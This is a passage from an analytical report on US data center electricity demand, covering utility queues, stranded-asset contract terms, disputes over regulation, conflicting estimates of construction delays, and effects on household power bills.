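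Nobody publishes a reliable count of duplicates, but requests far exceed the projects that look ready to build. In September, ERCOT put 66.4 GW in the top tier of its first batch study, or 13% of the capacity it had sorted, based on figures from National Law Review. The rest aren't necessarily duplicates, and KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that some developers were disputing ERCOT's decisions. But the chair of Texas's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

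### What happened to AEP Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped taking new data center requests in March 2023, according to Power Magazine. By the summer of 2025, fifty customers had asked for 30 GW (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*), about three times the peak demand of all the utility's existing customers.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered a special rate for data centers with new contracts for more than 25 MW (PUCO, 2025). According to the law firm Vorys, developers already in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay an estimated $10,000 to $100,000 for it, or lose their place. To go ahead after the study, they had to sign a long contract with large financial commitments. The figures below come from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

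| Stage | Capacity | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requests | Over 30 GW | 100% |
| Formal study requested | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | 43% |
| Contract signed | 5.6 GW | 19% |

Developers withdrew more than half of the capacity at the first step, though the fee was tiny compared with the cost of a data center. They already knew what contract would follow, so its commitments probably deterred them more than the fee did.

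These figures can't show how many of the missing 24 GW were duplicates. Some developers may have had no customer, and others may have moved real projects to states with easier terms. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the rate in court, told the Marietta Times that AEP never used the original 30 GW total for planning and hadn't lowered the forecast it gives PJM (*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). AEP Ohio says it will use the smaller total for PJM's transmission planning.

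The association has some evidence that AEP's numbers needed checking. In *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026), it says that state staff found AEP Ohio had counted data center demand more than once when calculating a transmission charge, and that AEP accepted the corrected figures. But this calculation was separate from the 30 GW queue.

AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12.2 GW before the new rate took effect. Those contracts make up 68% of the 17.9 GW of data center demand it is planning for, so most of that demand didn't have to pass the new test.

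Stricter terms haven't stopped growth at AEP Ohio's parent company, American Electric Power, which serves 11 states. Its contracted new demand doubled to 56 GW between October 2025 and February 2026, and its chief executive said that none of it was speculative because customers had signed agreements (T&D World, *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast*). About 36 GW of the February total was in Texas, equal to more than half of the demand that ERCOT later placed in its top tier across all companies. By October 2026, AEP's total had reached 84 GW, after a 22% jump that came mainly from SB Energy's 10.4 GW project in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Signed agreements are better evidence of future demand than requests, but their reliability depends on how much customers would lose by withdrawing.

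### Who pays if the customer leaves

A power plant or power line becomes a stranded asset if its revenue doesn't cover its cost because the expected customer never came or left early. Regulated utilities normally like to build, because customers repay the cost plus a return for shareholders. But they hesitate when regulators might not let them recover the money from other customers. Regulators are reluctant to allow this because those customers are usually households and small businesses.

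In Louisiana, Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's $50 billion Hyperion data center. The estimated cost of one, Waterford 5, has risen 63% to $1.755 billion, according to WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (2026). A consumer advocate told WWNO that Meta had agreed to pay more during its 15-year contract, but the plant will outlast the contract. If Entergy spread the cost evenly over 30 years, about $880 million would remain when the contract ended. Other customers might still need the plant by then, but they would bear the risk that they didn't.

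Utilities use three main contract terms to move this risk back to the data center:

- **Minimum payments** apply even if the customer uses less power than it reserved. With an 85% minimum, a data center that reserves 500 MW and uses 300 pays for 425. A developer who reserved 1,000 MW to be safe would pay for 850, so the rule also discourages inflated requests.
- **Exit fees** cover some of the remaining cost if the customer leaves before the contract ends.
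- **Collateral**, such as cash or a bank guarantee, protects the utility if the customer goes bankrupt and can't pay the other charges.

Regulators have combined these terms differently. EPRI reports the 85% minimum in Ohio. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) describes the Wisconsin terms, and Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026) describes the Michigan terms.

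| | AEP Ohio | We Energies, Wisconsin | DTE's contract with Google, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | New data center contracts over 25 MW | Customers of 100 MW or more | One 1 GW site |
| Length | 12 years | At least 15 years | 20 years |
| Minimum payment | 85% of reserved power | Full cost of plants built for the customer | 80% of reserved power |
| Leaving early | 3 years of payments | Not given | At least 15 years of minimum payments in total |
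| Collateral | Half of minimum charges, unless credit is strong | Required if credit rating is below A- | Not given |

Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, wanted a 90% minimum and an exit fee equal to full payment for the rest of the 20 years. If Google left after five years, it would apparently owe ten more years at 80% under the approved terms, which equals eight years of full payments. Under Nessel's proposal, it would owe 15 years of full payments.

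Technology companies usually accept that they should pay, but object to how much they must promise in advance. In Ohio, they and manufacturers proposed a 50 MW threshold for all kinds of large customers, with lower minimum payments and easier exits, according to News From The States. Regulators chose the stricter plan because they thought data centers posed a different risk.

Oracle sued Wisconsin's regulator in June over the A- credit-rating threshold. Because Oracle was rated BBB, its subsidiary at Stargate's Port Washington site would have to provide more than $100 million a year in cash deposits or bank guarantees, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin Regulators Refuse To Loosen Data Center Rules, Oracle Files Lawsuit* (2026). We Energies sided with Oracle, arguing that creditors would lose money only if Oracle first lost tens of billions of dollars in value. But We Energies plans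 to spend $19.3 billion on new generation over five years, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State Regulators Change We Energies’ Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026), so misjudging its largest customers could be very expensive. Even if the full $100 million were a cost, it would equal little more than two days of rent from a gigawatt of H100s.

### Microsoft's dispute in Wisconsin

Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, needs more than $500 million of transmission upgrades. The American Transmission Company (ATC), which will build them, normally spreads its costs among all its customers. Wisconsin's regulator can't make ATC charge data centers the full cost, because only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can do that. The state regulator instead told the utility We Energies to set a minimum transmission charge based on each data center's expected demand, according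 to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

In August 2026, ATC and We Energies asked FERC to approve a 15-year arrangement of this kind for Mount Pleasant. They hadn't consulted Microsoft, which protested on August 21. Microsoft said the exit fee could far exceed the equipment's remaining value, and that Microsoft would have no clear way to question spending on its behalf. It also said large customers could pay twice for the same facilities, Utility Dive reported. Microsoft wanted more scrutiny of the contract between ATC and We Energies because We Energies' parent company is ATC's largest shareholder.

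Wisconsin's Citizens Utility Board protested the same day, fearing the charge was too low. The charge would use ATC's standard rates, which the board expects won't cover the cost of serving such a large customer. Both objections could be right, since a charge can be too low for a customer who stays and too high for one who leaves early.

The upgrades would cost only about 1% of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt data center, so a delay could easily cost Microsoft more than a bad contract. Microsoft had already accepted imperfect terms. In June it asked Wisconsin's regulator to reopen the case, partly to correct errors in its power contract. The regulator declined, and Microsoft signed in July even though the contract still limited where its power plants could be, a restriction that regulators had struck out (Kiefer, 2026, *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power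 plant provision*).

Standard contracts would avoid some of these disputes. FERC has standard terms for power plants connecting to the grid but not yet for large loads. PowerHouse Hillwood, which plans a $20 billion data center in Joliet, Illinois, made this argument to FERC after the utility ComEd canceled an agreement in a dispute over when a deposit was due. Holland & Knight noted that several grid operators' November proposals include standard cost agreements, though the terms would still differ by region.

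### Secret plans and poor forecasts

A company that announces a site early may face higher land prices, organized opposition and rivals who want the same substation. Meta negotiated in Louisiana through a shell company, Laidley LLC, and the governor and dozens of state officials signed nondisclosure agreements. Entergy has attributed Waterford 5's higher cost to ground conditions, labor and equipment, but it keeps the detailed spending secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor added.

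Companies benefit from keeping their data center operations and sites secret, but this leaves planners unsure how much power the industry will need. Mural and colleagues cite forecasts of US data centers' electricity use in 2030 that range from about 200 TWh to over 1,000 TWh (average demand of 23 GW to 114 GW), and attribute part of the spread to this secrecy. The low end is hardly credible now, since data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, but even without it the range is too wide to decide how many power plants to build.

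More disclosure would help most with duplicate requests for power. Texas makes developers disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but a developer can still request the same gigawatt in Texas and Ohio, and each utility may count it. ERCOT's audit could improve its forecasts even though ERCOT is keeping individual companies' answers confidential. A confidential national register could identify duplicates across state lines without revealing companies' plans to competitors. Some uncertainty would remain, because the companies themselves don't know how much computing they will want in 2030.

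### Spare capacity that nobody wants to fund

Suppose a $1 billion transmission line would let five developers open their data centers sooner, and each would gain $300 million. The line is worth building because the total gain is $1.5 billion, but no developer would pay for it alone. If the first applicant has to pay for the line, each developer also has a reason to wait for another to apply.

A grid operator that studies projects in groups can divide the cost among them, but not among customers who haven't applied yet. A 765-kilovolt line can carry six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line, according to AEP Ohio (2026), so building one large line is often better than building several small ones. But a developer who needs only the smaller line has no reason to pay for extra capacity for future competitors.

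Rules that make data centers pay for their own upgrades protect households but can worsen this problem. SPP's proposal, for example, would charge a large customer for the excess cost of its upgrades for up to 40 years, which would encourage the customer to ask for the smallest upgrade that will work. Someone still has to pay for the spare lines and plants that everyone relies on during a heat wave or breakdown, which is partly why PJM plans to buy extra capacity for its whole region.

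### Federal attempts to coordinate

In October 2025, the Energy Department tried to speed up grid connections by asking FERC for national rules. It used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the energy secretary propose rules that FERC must consider. FERC (2026) cited the request in its June order to PJM, but 13 months after the request, the result was six different sets of regional proposals. The proposals are progress, because many of the regions' existing rules barely covered the subject, but most of the changes still need FERC's approval.

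The Department of Energy can act more directly on land it owns. At the former uranium plant in Piketon, Ohio, where OpenAI has leased a campus, the department reached an agreement with SB Energy and AEP on 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from gas. The US–Japan trade agreement provides $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the gas plants, according to Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE*. SB Energy will pay for the new transmission lines and has promised to make excess capacity available to the grid. A single company rarely funds spare capacity like this, and the arrangement probably makes sense only because the campus is so large.

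Building on federal land doesn't remove the need for other approvals. AEP Ohio still needs the state siting board's permission for new lines, and PJM has to study the project. It plans to do so under its "state agreement approach," which lets states sponsor transmission they agree to pay for (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). In March, AEP Ohio expected power to start flowing in 2029, a year after OpenAI's first computing capacity is due. The campus may therefore have to run on its own generators at first.

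Public loans for closed nuclear plants reduce costs more than they improve coordination. The Department of Energy's $1 billion loan to Constellation covers about 60% of the expected cost of restarting the Three Mile Island reactor. But Microsoft had agreed to buy the power 14 months before the loan, and Constellation was already working on the restart, so the loan probably made the project cheaper rather than causing it to go ahead. A loan could matter more to an owner with weaker finances and no buyer like Microsoft.

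In spring 2026, Microsoft and other technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to pay for the power delivery upgrades their data centers need and keep those costs off household bills. The pledge may make it easier for regulators to demand full payment, but it doesn't include a method for calculating the bill. Microsoft cited the pledge while contesting ATC's charges. A rate or contract that a regulator can enforce protects households better.

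Governments also work against one another. On the same day Michigan regulators approved Google's power contracts, Wayne County commissioners overrode a veto of a tax exemption worth more than $125 million to the project. Places that compete for data centers with tax breaks give up some of the money they could have used to deal with the data centers' effects.

### Planning in China

China builds power plants much faster than the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported about 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 540 GW (16%) more than a year earlier. The United States has added 172 GW since 2010. About 435 GW of China's increase was wind and solar, which PJM's method would count as only about 80 GW at peak times, but China also added a lot of coal power.

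The Chinese government can plan power plants and long transmission lines together, and state-owned companies can build them before customers have signed contracts. An AI company in China is therefore less likely to wait years for power. This approach also leaves spare capacity that earns little. Many coal plants run only about half the time, and the grid can't use all the available wind and solar power.

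China has wasted money on data centers too. In 2022, the government chose eight regions as national computing hubs, and local governments and investors then announced hundreds of AI data centers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. Some sites were too far from customers, and others had chips poorly suited to the work. Much of that capacity may be in use by now. The episode still looks a lot like a queue full of speculative requests, except that developers had already built the projects.

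China has plentiful electricity but isn't ahead of the United States in AI computing, mainly because it has trouble getting advanced chips, partly as a result of American export controls. Chinese planning has greatly eased the limit on electricity, but the shortage of chips was the tighter limit. The planning does show that a country can build power plants ahead of demand if it is willing to pay for plants that may sit idle.

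### The case for competition

American companies might not have built faster under a national plan. Planners would have had to choose a demand forecast before ChatGPT's success, or revise one every few months afterward. Private companies could try several approaches at once. Crusoe installed gas turbines in Abilene while Amazon used the grid in Indiana, and xAI opened a data center in 122 days. A planner who had to approve one standard approach might have rejected some of these as too expensive or risky.

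Similarly, power developers in Texas added batteries in response to electricity prices, without a central planner deciding how many the state needed. Works in Progress reports that maximum solar output on ERCOT's grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. As solar power made midday electricity cheaper, developers added batteries to sell power at more expensive hours. Battery output grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW by October 2025. Federal tax credits also helped.

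Competition works less well for infrastructure that companies have to share. A company can outbid a rival for a turbine, but that doesn't shorten the ten years a major transmission line can take to complete. The fastest projects also took the best sites and the available equipment, so later developers can't all copy them. And nobody can know whether a national plan would have been faster than competition over the past four years.

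Wisconsin has tried combining state planning with competitive bidding. From the 1970s, its regulator led the writing of 20-year power plans, which it revised every two years, according to Insight on Business' *Data center boom revives debate over how to plan Wisconsin’s energy future*. In 1993, it let outside developers bid to build the plants those plans called for, and the winning gas plant saved We Energies' customers an estimated $66 million. But the planning process became so slow that lawmakers abolished it after a near-blackout. Consumer advocates now want the state to take a larger planning role again, while utilities are happy with the current system.

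## How much planned capacity has been delayed

Developers announce far more data centers than they build. The research firm Aterio (2026) counted almost 170 GW of US capacity announced in 2025, about 20 times what opened that year. Most published delay figures come from private firms that track projects through announcements, permits and satellite images. Because a delay is measured from a promised date, firms that include every announced project find many more delays than firms that leave out doubtful ones.

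### The claim that half of 2026 capacity is late

The best-known estimate comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected that 30–50% of the data center capacity due to open in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. In February 2026, Sightline was tracking 777 data centers worldwide that were larger than 50 MW and had been announced since January 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Of that capacity, 5 GW was under construction and the other 11 GW had only been announced, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026).

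That range is more optimistic than it sounds. If none of the 11 GW opened in time, 69% of planned capacity would be late. For only half to be late, developers would have to finish 3 GW of it by December, even though they hadn't visibly started building it in February and construction usually takes 12–18 months.

Sightline also found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Semafor reported that another 10% quietly changed their opening dates. Some other articles apply the same percentages to capacity instead of the number of projects.

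Several outlets misreported Sightline's 2026 forecast as a claim that half of American data centers would be delayed or canceled. Examples include Sims (2026), *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, and TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. The forecast was worldwide and covered only delays. Sightline had recorded just nine cancellations. Delayed data centers still add capacity, usually within a year or two.

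The count of nine is probably too low, because developers rarely announce that they have abandoned a project. A 5 GW project called Data City was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. There has been no news of it since the announcement, and satellite images show no work at the site, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

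*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the forecast in July and attributed it to Currence, an energy intelligence firm. Currence's figures are the same as Sightline's from February, including the 777 projects, so they are neither a mid-year update nor independent confirmation.

### How half can slip while construction sets records

Suppose developers finish 6 GW of data centers one year and plan to finish 18 GW the next. If half of the planned capacity is delayed, they still finish 9 GW, 50% more than the year before.

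Nearly 6 GW of data center capacity opened in 2025, a record, according to Sightline figures reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If 30–50% of the 16 GW due in 2026 is delayed, 8–11 GW will still open that year, at least a third more than in 2025.

Delays can persist every year without slowing growth. If planned capacity doubles every year and half of each year's planned capacity opens one year late, completed capacity also doubles every year, though it is always 25% below that year's plan. Growth slows only if a larger share is delayed or the delays get longer.

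### What the other trackers count

A larger share of planned capacity now appears to be running late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) uses Aterio's data on individual sites, which comes from permits, company statements and satellite images. In the past, about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time. In May 2026 the bank expected about 60% of the capacity due over the following year to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity due over two years. Press reports were still citing this estimate in the autumn, but some described it as the share that would ever be built.

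Goldman Sachs also describes 13.6 GW as "scheduled" for 2026, but that figure seems to include the discount for delays already. It almost equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW the bank forecast for the rest of the year. Without the discount, plans for the last three quarters would be roughly:

11.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 19 GW

Adding the first quarter gives 21 GW for the year. In June, the investment bank Jefferies found that developers planned to open a similar total, 24 GW, in 2026 but had only 12 GW under construction, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*.

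According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the satellite analytics company SynMax looked at construction progress and found that about 40% of the sites due in 2026 could be more than three months late. The companies involved denied this. SynMax's measure would count a site due in June as late if it opened in October, even though a year-end count would treat it as on time.

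SemiAnalysis rejects the claim that half of 2026 capacity is in trouble. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites. SemiAnalysis generally treats a project as speculative until it has at least two of land, a power supply and permits. Over six months, its year-end forecast changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. The forecast has been stable but could still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it.

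Its criticism of Sightline's construction count is better supported. In November, Cleanview counted 58 GW under construction in the United States, using satellite images to date when work began on each building's foundation and steel. Developers had started 24.7 GW of that capacity from April through October, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026), so roughly 30 GW must already have been under construction at the end of March. In February, Sightline had counted less than 15 GW worldwide for 2026 and 2027 combined.

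Part of the gap arises because Sightline's list leaves out smaller projects and those announced before 2024. The real estate firm CBRE reported even less capacity, 5.99 GW under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 GW a year earlier. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* presented this drop as the first national slowdown since 2020, but CBRE's count apparently covers only established markets. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that 77% of capacity under development is now in newer markets such as West Texas and Louisiana. Steele's firm, JLL, counted 66 GW under construction across North America in mid-2026.

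| Tracker | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | February | Announced projects over 50 MW, worldwide | 16 GW due in 2026, 5 GW of it under construction; 30–50% expected to be late |
| Goldman Sachs | May | US sites in Aterio's database | About 60% of the next year's capacity expected on time |
| Jefferies | June | Developers' plans for US sites | 24 GW due in 2026, 12 GW of it under construction |
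| SemiAnalysis | June | Filings and satellite images, without speculative projects | 2026 forecast changed by less than 5% in six months |
| JLL | Mid-year | Construction in North America | 66 GW under construction |
| Cleanview | November | Satellite images of US buildings | 58 GW under construction |

The trackers disagree about 2027 for similar reasons. JPMorgan found that construction hadn't begun on about 60% of the capacity planned for that year, according to Goldman (2026), in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*. Barkin and colleagues considered three-quarters of the 2027 capacity they counted, or about 25 GW, to be under construction by November. Both could be right if JPMorgan's total includes many more doubtful projects, since 25 GW would be 40% of a 63 GW total.

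Jefferies thinks the United States can realistically add 15–20 GW of capacity a year and considers forecasts of 40 GW for 2027 or 2028 close to fantasy. Goldman Sachs forecasts 36.3 GW for 2027, even after allowing for delays, and SemiAnalysis forecasts 62.2 GW for 2028.

Construction starts may be the earliest sign of a slowdown. They fell from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter to 8.4 GW in the third, then recovered in October, with 4.6 GW in that month alone. Three buildings accounted for more than a third of the October total, so starting work at one campus a few weeks earlier or later can change the trend.

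### Late sites and stalled ones

Epoch AI doesn't produce an overall delay rate, but its *Changelog* (2026) records changes at individual sites. In April, Epoch AI moved its date for 600 MW at Stargate's Abilene campus from the start of that month to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Abilene was months late, but most of its capacity had arrived by late November.

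Experienced companies have delays too. Aterio's *U.S. AI Data Center Development Reaccelerates in January* (2026) reports that only about 260 MW of new capacity looked ready in the last quarter of 2025 at Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes the New Carlisle campus. That was half of what Amazon's plans had implied. A year-end count would have classed the other half as late, but New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March.

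Fermi America, which is planning a 17 GW campus in Amarillo, Texas, raised $746 million from investors in 2025. It expected to open the first building in April 2026 and generate 1 GW by the end of the year. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) reports that satellite images from April showed no buildings going up, although Fermi said on its website that the first phase of construction was complete. Fermi's missing 1 GW counts nearly four times as much as Amazon's 260 MW in a delay rate measured by capacity.

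Satellite images are better evidence than press releases, but they don't measure power directly. Epoch AI estimates it partly from the size and number of cooling fans, and the result can be off by a factor of two, according to Jacobs in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. A finished roof with working fans also doesn't prove that all the chips inside are running.

Whether construction has begun is still a useful guide to a project's risk of delay. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts total development time at 5.3 years for hyperscalers and 8.4 years for everyone else. Construction takes hyperscalers about 2.3 years and others 2.7, so most of the difference comes before construction begins. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, so many of those could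 stall long before construction.

### Why projects are late

Analysts name the same few causes of delay but rank them differently. Goldman Sachs considers shortages of supplies and labor the most common cause. The brokerage Bernstein puts power first, ahead of capital, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that CBRE now considers community engagement as much of a constraint as getting power. None of these rankings includes the amount of capacity each cause has delayed.

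A breakdown of delays by cause would be hard to produce, because one project can have several problems at once. The developers of Stargate's New Mexico site first planned to use gas turbines, but the state questioned whether the emissions would stay under the permit limits. The developers switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and FERC staff then began a longer review. Opponents fought the project throughout. Oracle, the site's customer, told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power until 2029. An analyst could reasonably attribute the delay to equipment, permits, power or local opposition.

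Companies may also have a financial reason to blame events outside their control, because contracts commonly excuse a company for such events but not for its own poor planning. Oracle issued a force majeure notice over the New Mexico site to protect itself from the cost of a delay or cancellation, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026).

Poor planning can delay a project more than equipment shortages do. At Nebius's New Jersey site, the developer DataOne set an unrealistic schedule of four months for the first 50 MW. The work took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast. Late deliveries explained about two months of the delay. Much of the rest was spent installing power and cooling equipment, which took far longer than putting up the building.

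Financing problems are easy to mistake for construction problems. Fermi couldn't raise the money to build because it had no tenant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Financing disputes and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs helped end the Abilene expansion, according to PowerStack's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026).

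Local opposition probably explains less of the delay in 2026 than its press coverage suggests. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that were "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter. That total again combines blocked projects with delayed ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly stops early-stage projects, so it would mainly reduce capacity in later years.

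### Capacity added in 2025 and 2026

The best available figure for 2025 is Goldman Sachs's 8.5 GW, up from 6.4 GW in 2024. It covers US data centers of all kinds, while Sightline's lower figure of nearly 6 GW leaves out smaller and older projects.

Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of new capacity in the first quarter of 2026, and its forecast for the rest of the year would bring the total to 13.7 GW. That would require an average of 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter. At the first quarter's pace, the year's total would be only 8.8 GW. But the pace probably rose, since JLL found that developers completed over 2 GW around Dallas and 1.7 GW around Austin and San Antonio in the first half of the year. Large sites such as Abilene grew quickly after that.

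The grid is one reason to expect a little less than the full forecast. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. Data centers with their own power plants can add to that, but Cleanview expected them to total only about 3 GW by the end of 2026.

Estimates of total operating capacity differ too much to show how much planned capacity has been delayed. Cleanview counted 65 GW in November, while Goldman Sachs's figures imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025. The 20 GW gap is too large to be one year's growth, so it must partly reflect different definitions, such as IT power in one count and facility power in another.

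The United States added an estimated 8.5 GW in 2025 and will add an estimated 13 GW (plausibly 10 to 15 GW) in 2026.

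## How the constraints feed back on one another

The roughly 13 GW of data centers that the United States will add in 2026 affects how much it can add in later years. New sites earn money that helps pay for more sites, but they also use up spare power and can provoke opposition from voters.

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. A reinforcing loop amplifies an initial change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links in which more of one thing means less of the next.

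The evidence for these links varies widely in strength. Below, "measured" means that data show the effect and its rough size, "plausible" means that there is a clear mechanism and some supporting evidence, and "conjectured" means that the link rests mainly on argument.

| Loop | Type | Links and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Reinforcing | Computing earns revenue (plausible); revenue buys more computing (measured) |
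| Suppliers | Reinforcing | Firm orders lead suppliers to expand (measured); more equipment allows more building and more orders (plausible) |
| Powered sites | Balancing | Scarce power makes powered sites more valuable (measured); higher values attract investment in power (plausible); new supply eases the shortage (conjectured) |
| Bills | Balancing | New demand raises bills (measured in some places, but not true everywhere); bills move voters (plausible); voters bring restrictions (measured); restrictions reduce construction (plausible) |
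| Emergency rules | Reinforcing | Uncertain rules deter power plants (plausible); too few plants cause a shortage (measured); the shortage brings emergency rules (measured); those rules add uncertainty (plausible) |
| On-site gas | Reinforcing | Grid delays lead companies to on-site gas (measured); their orders lengthen turbine waits (plausible); longer waits delay plants for the grid (plausible); fewer grid plants mean longer delays (conjectured) |

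The last two loops limit growth even though they are reinforcing, because they worsen the shortage. The loop through powered sites is balancing, but it helps growth by counteracting the shortage.

### Loops that sustain growth

AI revenue has grown along with computing capacity. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and higher rental prices for H100 chips suggest customers wanted more computing than they could get. But better models also increase revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from capacity.

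A rough calculation shows that this loop couldn't pay for the whole build-out. At $2.40 per chip per hour, a gigawatt of H100s rented all year earns about $16 billion. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt at $8.5 billion, including replacing old hardware. The remaining $7.5 billion would buy 0.17 GW at $44 billion per gigawatt, so capacity funded only by its own earnings would grow by at most 17% a year. The world's AI capacity grew by roughly a third in 2026. The rest of the money came from other businesses' profits and from investors and lenders who expect AI revenue to keep rising.

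That expectation has looked doubtful before. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom*, an opinion article from November 2025, estimated that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had invested over $560 billion in AI in two years and reported only $35 billion of revenue from it. AI revenue and investment have both grown a great deal since then.

Firm orders have persuaded some suppliers to expand. GE Vernova is raising its turbine output toward 30 GW a year, though manufacturers are cautious after past busts. Utilities are also expanding, but their credit ratings limit how much they can borrow. Duke Energy has a $103 billion investment plan and needs roughly $10 billion of new equity from 2027 to 2030, according to Morning Energy's *Prove It* (2026). Its cash flow was 14.8% of its debt at the end of 2025, just below the 15% that Moody's expects for its rating. A signed data center contract,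 unlike a speculative request, helps a utility justify this spending to regulators and investors.

A power shortage also makes sites with power more valuable. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) estimates that a site with its chips delivered but no electricity loses $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt in a year. Developers have usually spent less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, so they have good reason to invest in power. They already control land for an estimated 272 GW, and the article predicts that local opposition will make them seek more backup sites. If so, they would file more of the duplicate requests described earlier, lengthening the queue just as fewer projects were likely to succeed.

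### What data centers do to household bills

Utilities have fixed costs, such as power lines, that don't depend on how much electricity customers use. New demand spreads these costs over more sales. It lowers the average rate if serving it adds less cost per kilowatt-hour than customers already pay on average:

average rate = (fixed costs + energy price × sales) ÷ sales

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $6 billion a year, sells 100 TWh a year and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy. Its average rate is therefore 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data center operators then request another 10 TWh a year.

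| What happens | New average rate |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity is enough, and energy still costs 4 cents | 9.5 cents |
| The utility spends another $1 billion a year on plants and lines | 10.4 cents |
| The utility builds nothing, and tight supply raises the energy price to 5 cents | 10.5 cents |
| The utility spends the $1 billion, but the data centers never open | 11.0 cents |

In the third case, the higher energy price applies to all 110 TWh. An increase of only about 0.55 cents would cancel the saving from using spare capacity.

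*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that data centers lowered household electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. To isolate the effect of data centers, the study uses the length of each state's highways in a 1947 interstate plan. Data centers tend to follow fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways. The method assumes that, after adjusting for population and economic output, the plan affects today's rates only through data centers.

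The study reports that doubling data center capacity cut household rates by 3.5%. But its coefficient applies to a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling implies a cut of about 2.4%, with a 95% range of roughly 1–8%. A simpler comparison within each state over time found almost no effect.

By contrast, *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the arrival of data centers raised household electricity rates by 2.1%. The estimate uses data on individual utilities from 2010 to 2024. The increase was larger in restructured markets, where power plants compete to sell electricity, and smaller where utilities made fuller use of their equipment.

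The two studies cover similar years, so timing doesn't explain their disagreement. Watten and colleagues compare states within the same region, which can hide costs that neighboring states share. Their method also depends heavily on the assumption about highways. But Meeks and colleagues' finding about equipment use supports the idea that spreading fixed costs helps. The past effect was probably a few percent in either direction.

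Studies of individual neighborhoods can't settle the question either, because regulators usually set household rates for a utility's whole territory. People who live beside a data center therefore pay about the same rates as people far from it. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found weak, mixed and small effects on local bills.

### PJM, Virginia and Texas

Both national studies end before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. According to Utility Dive (2026), PJM's market monitor attributed $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026 to existing and forecast data centers. If suppliers passed on all of that, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month.

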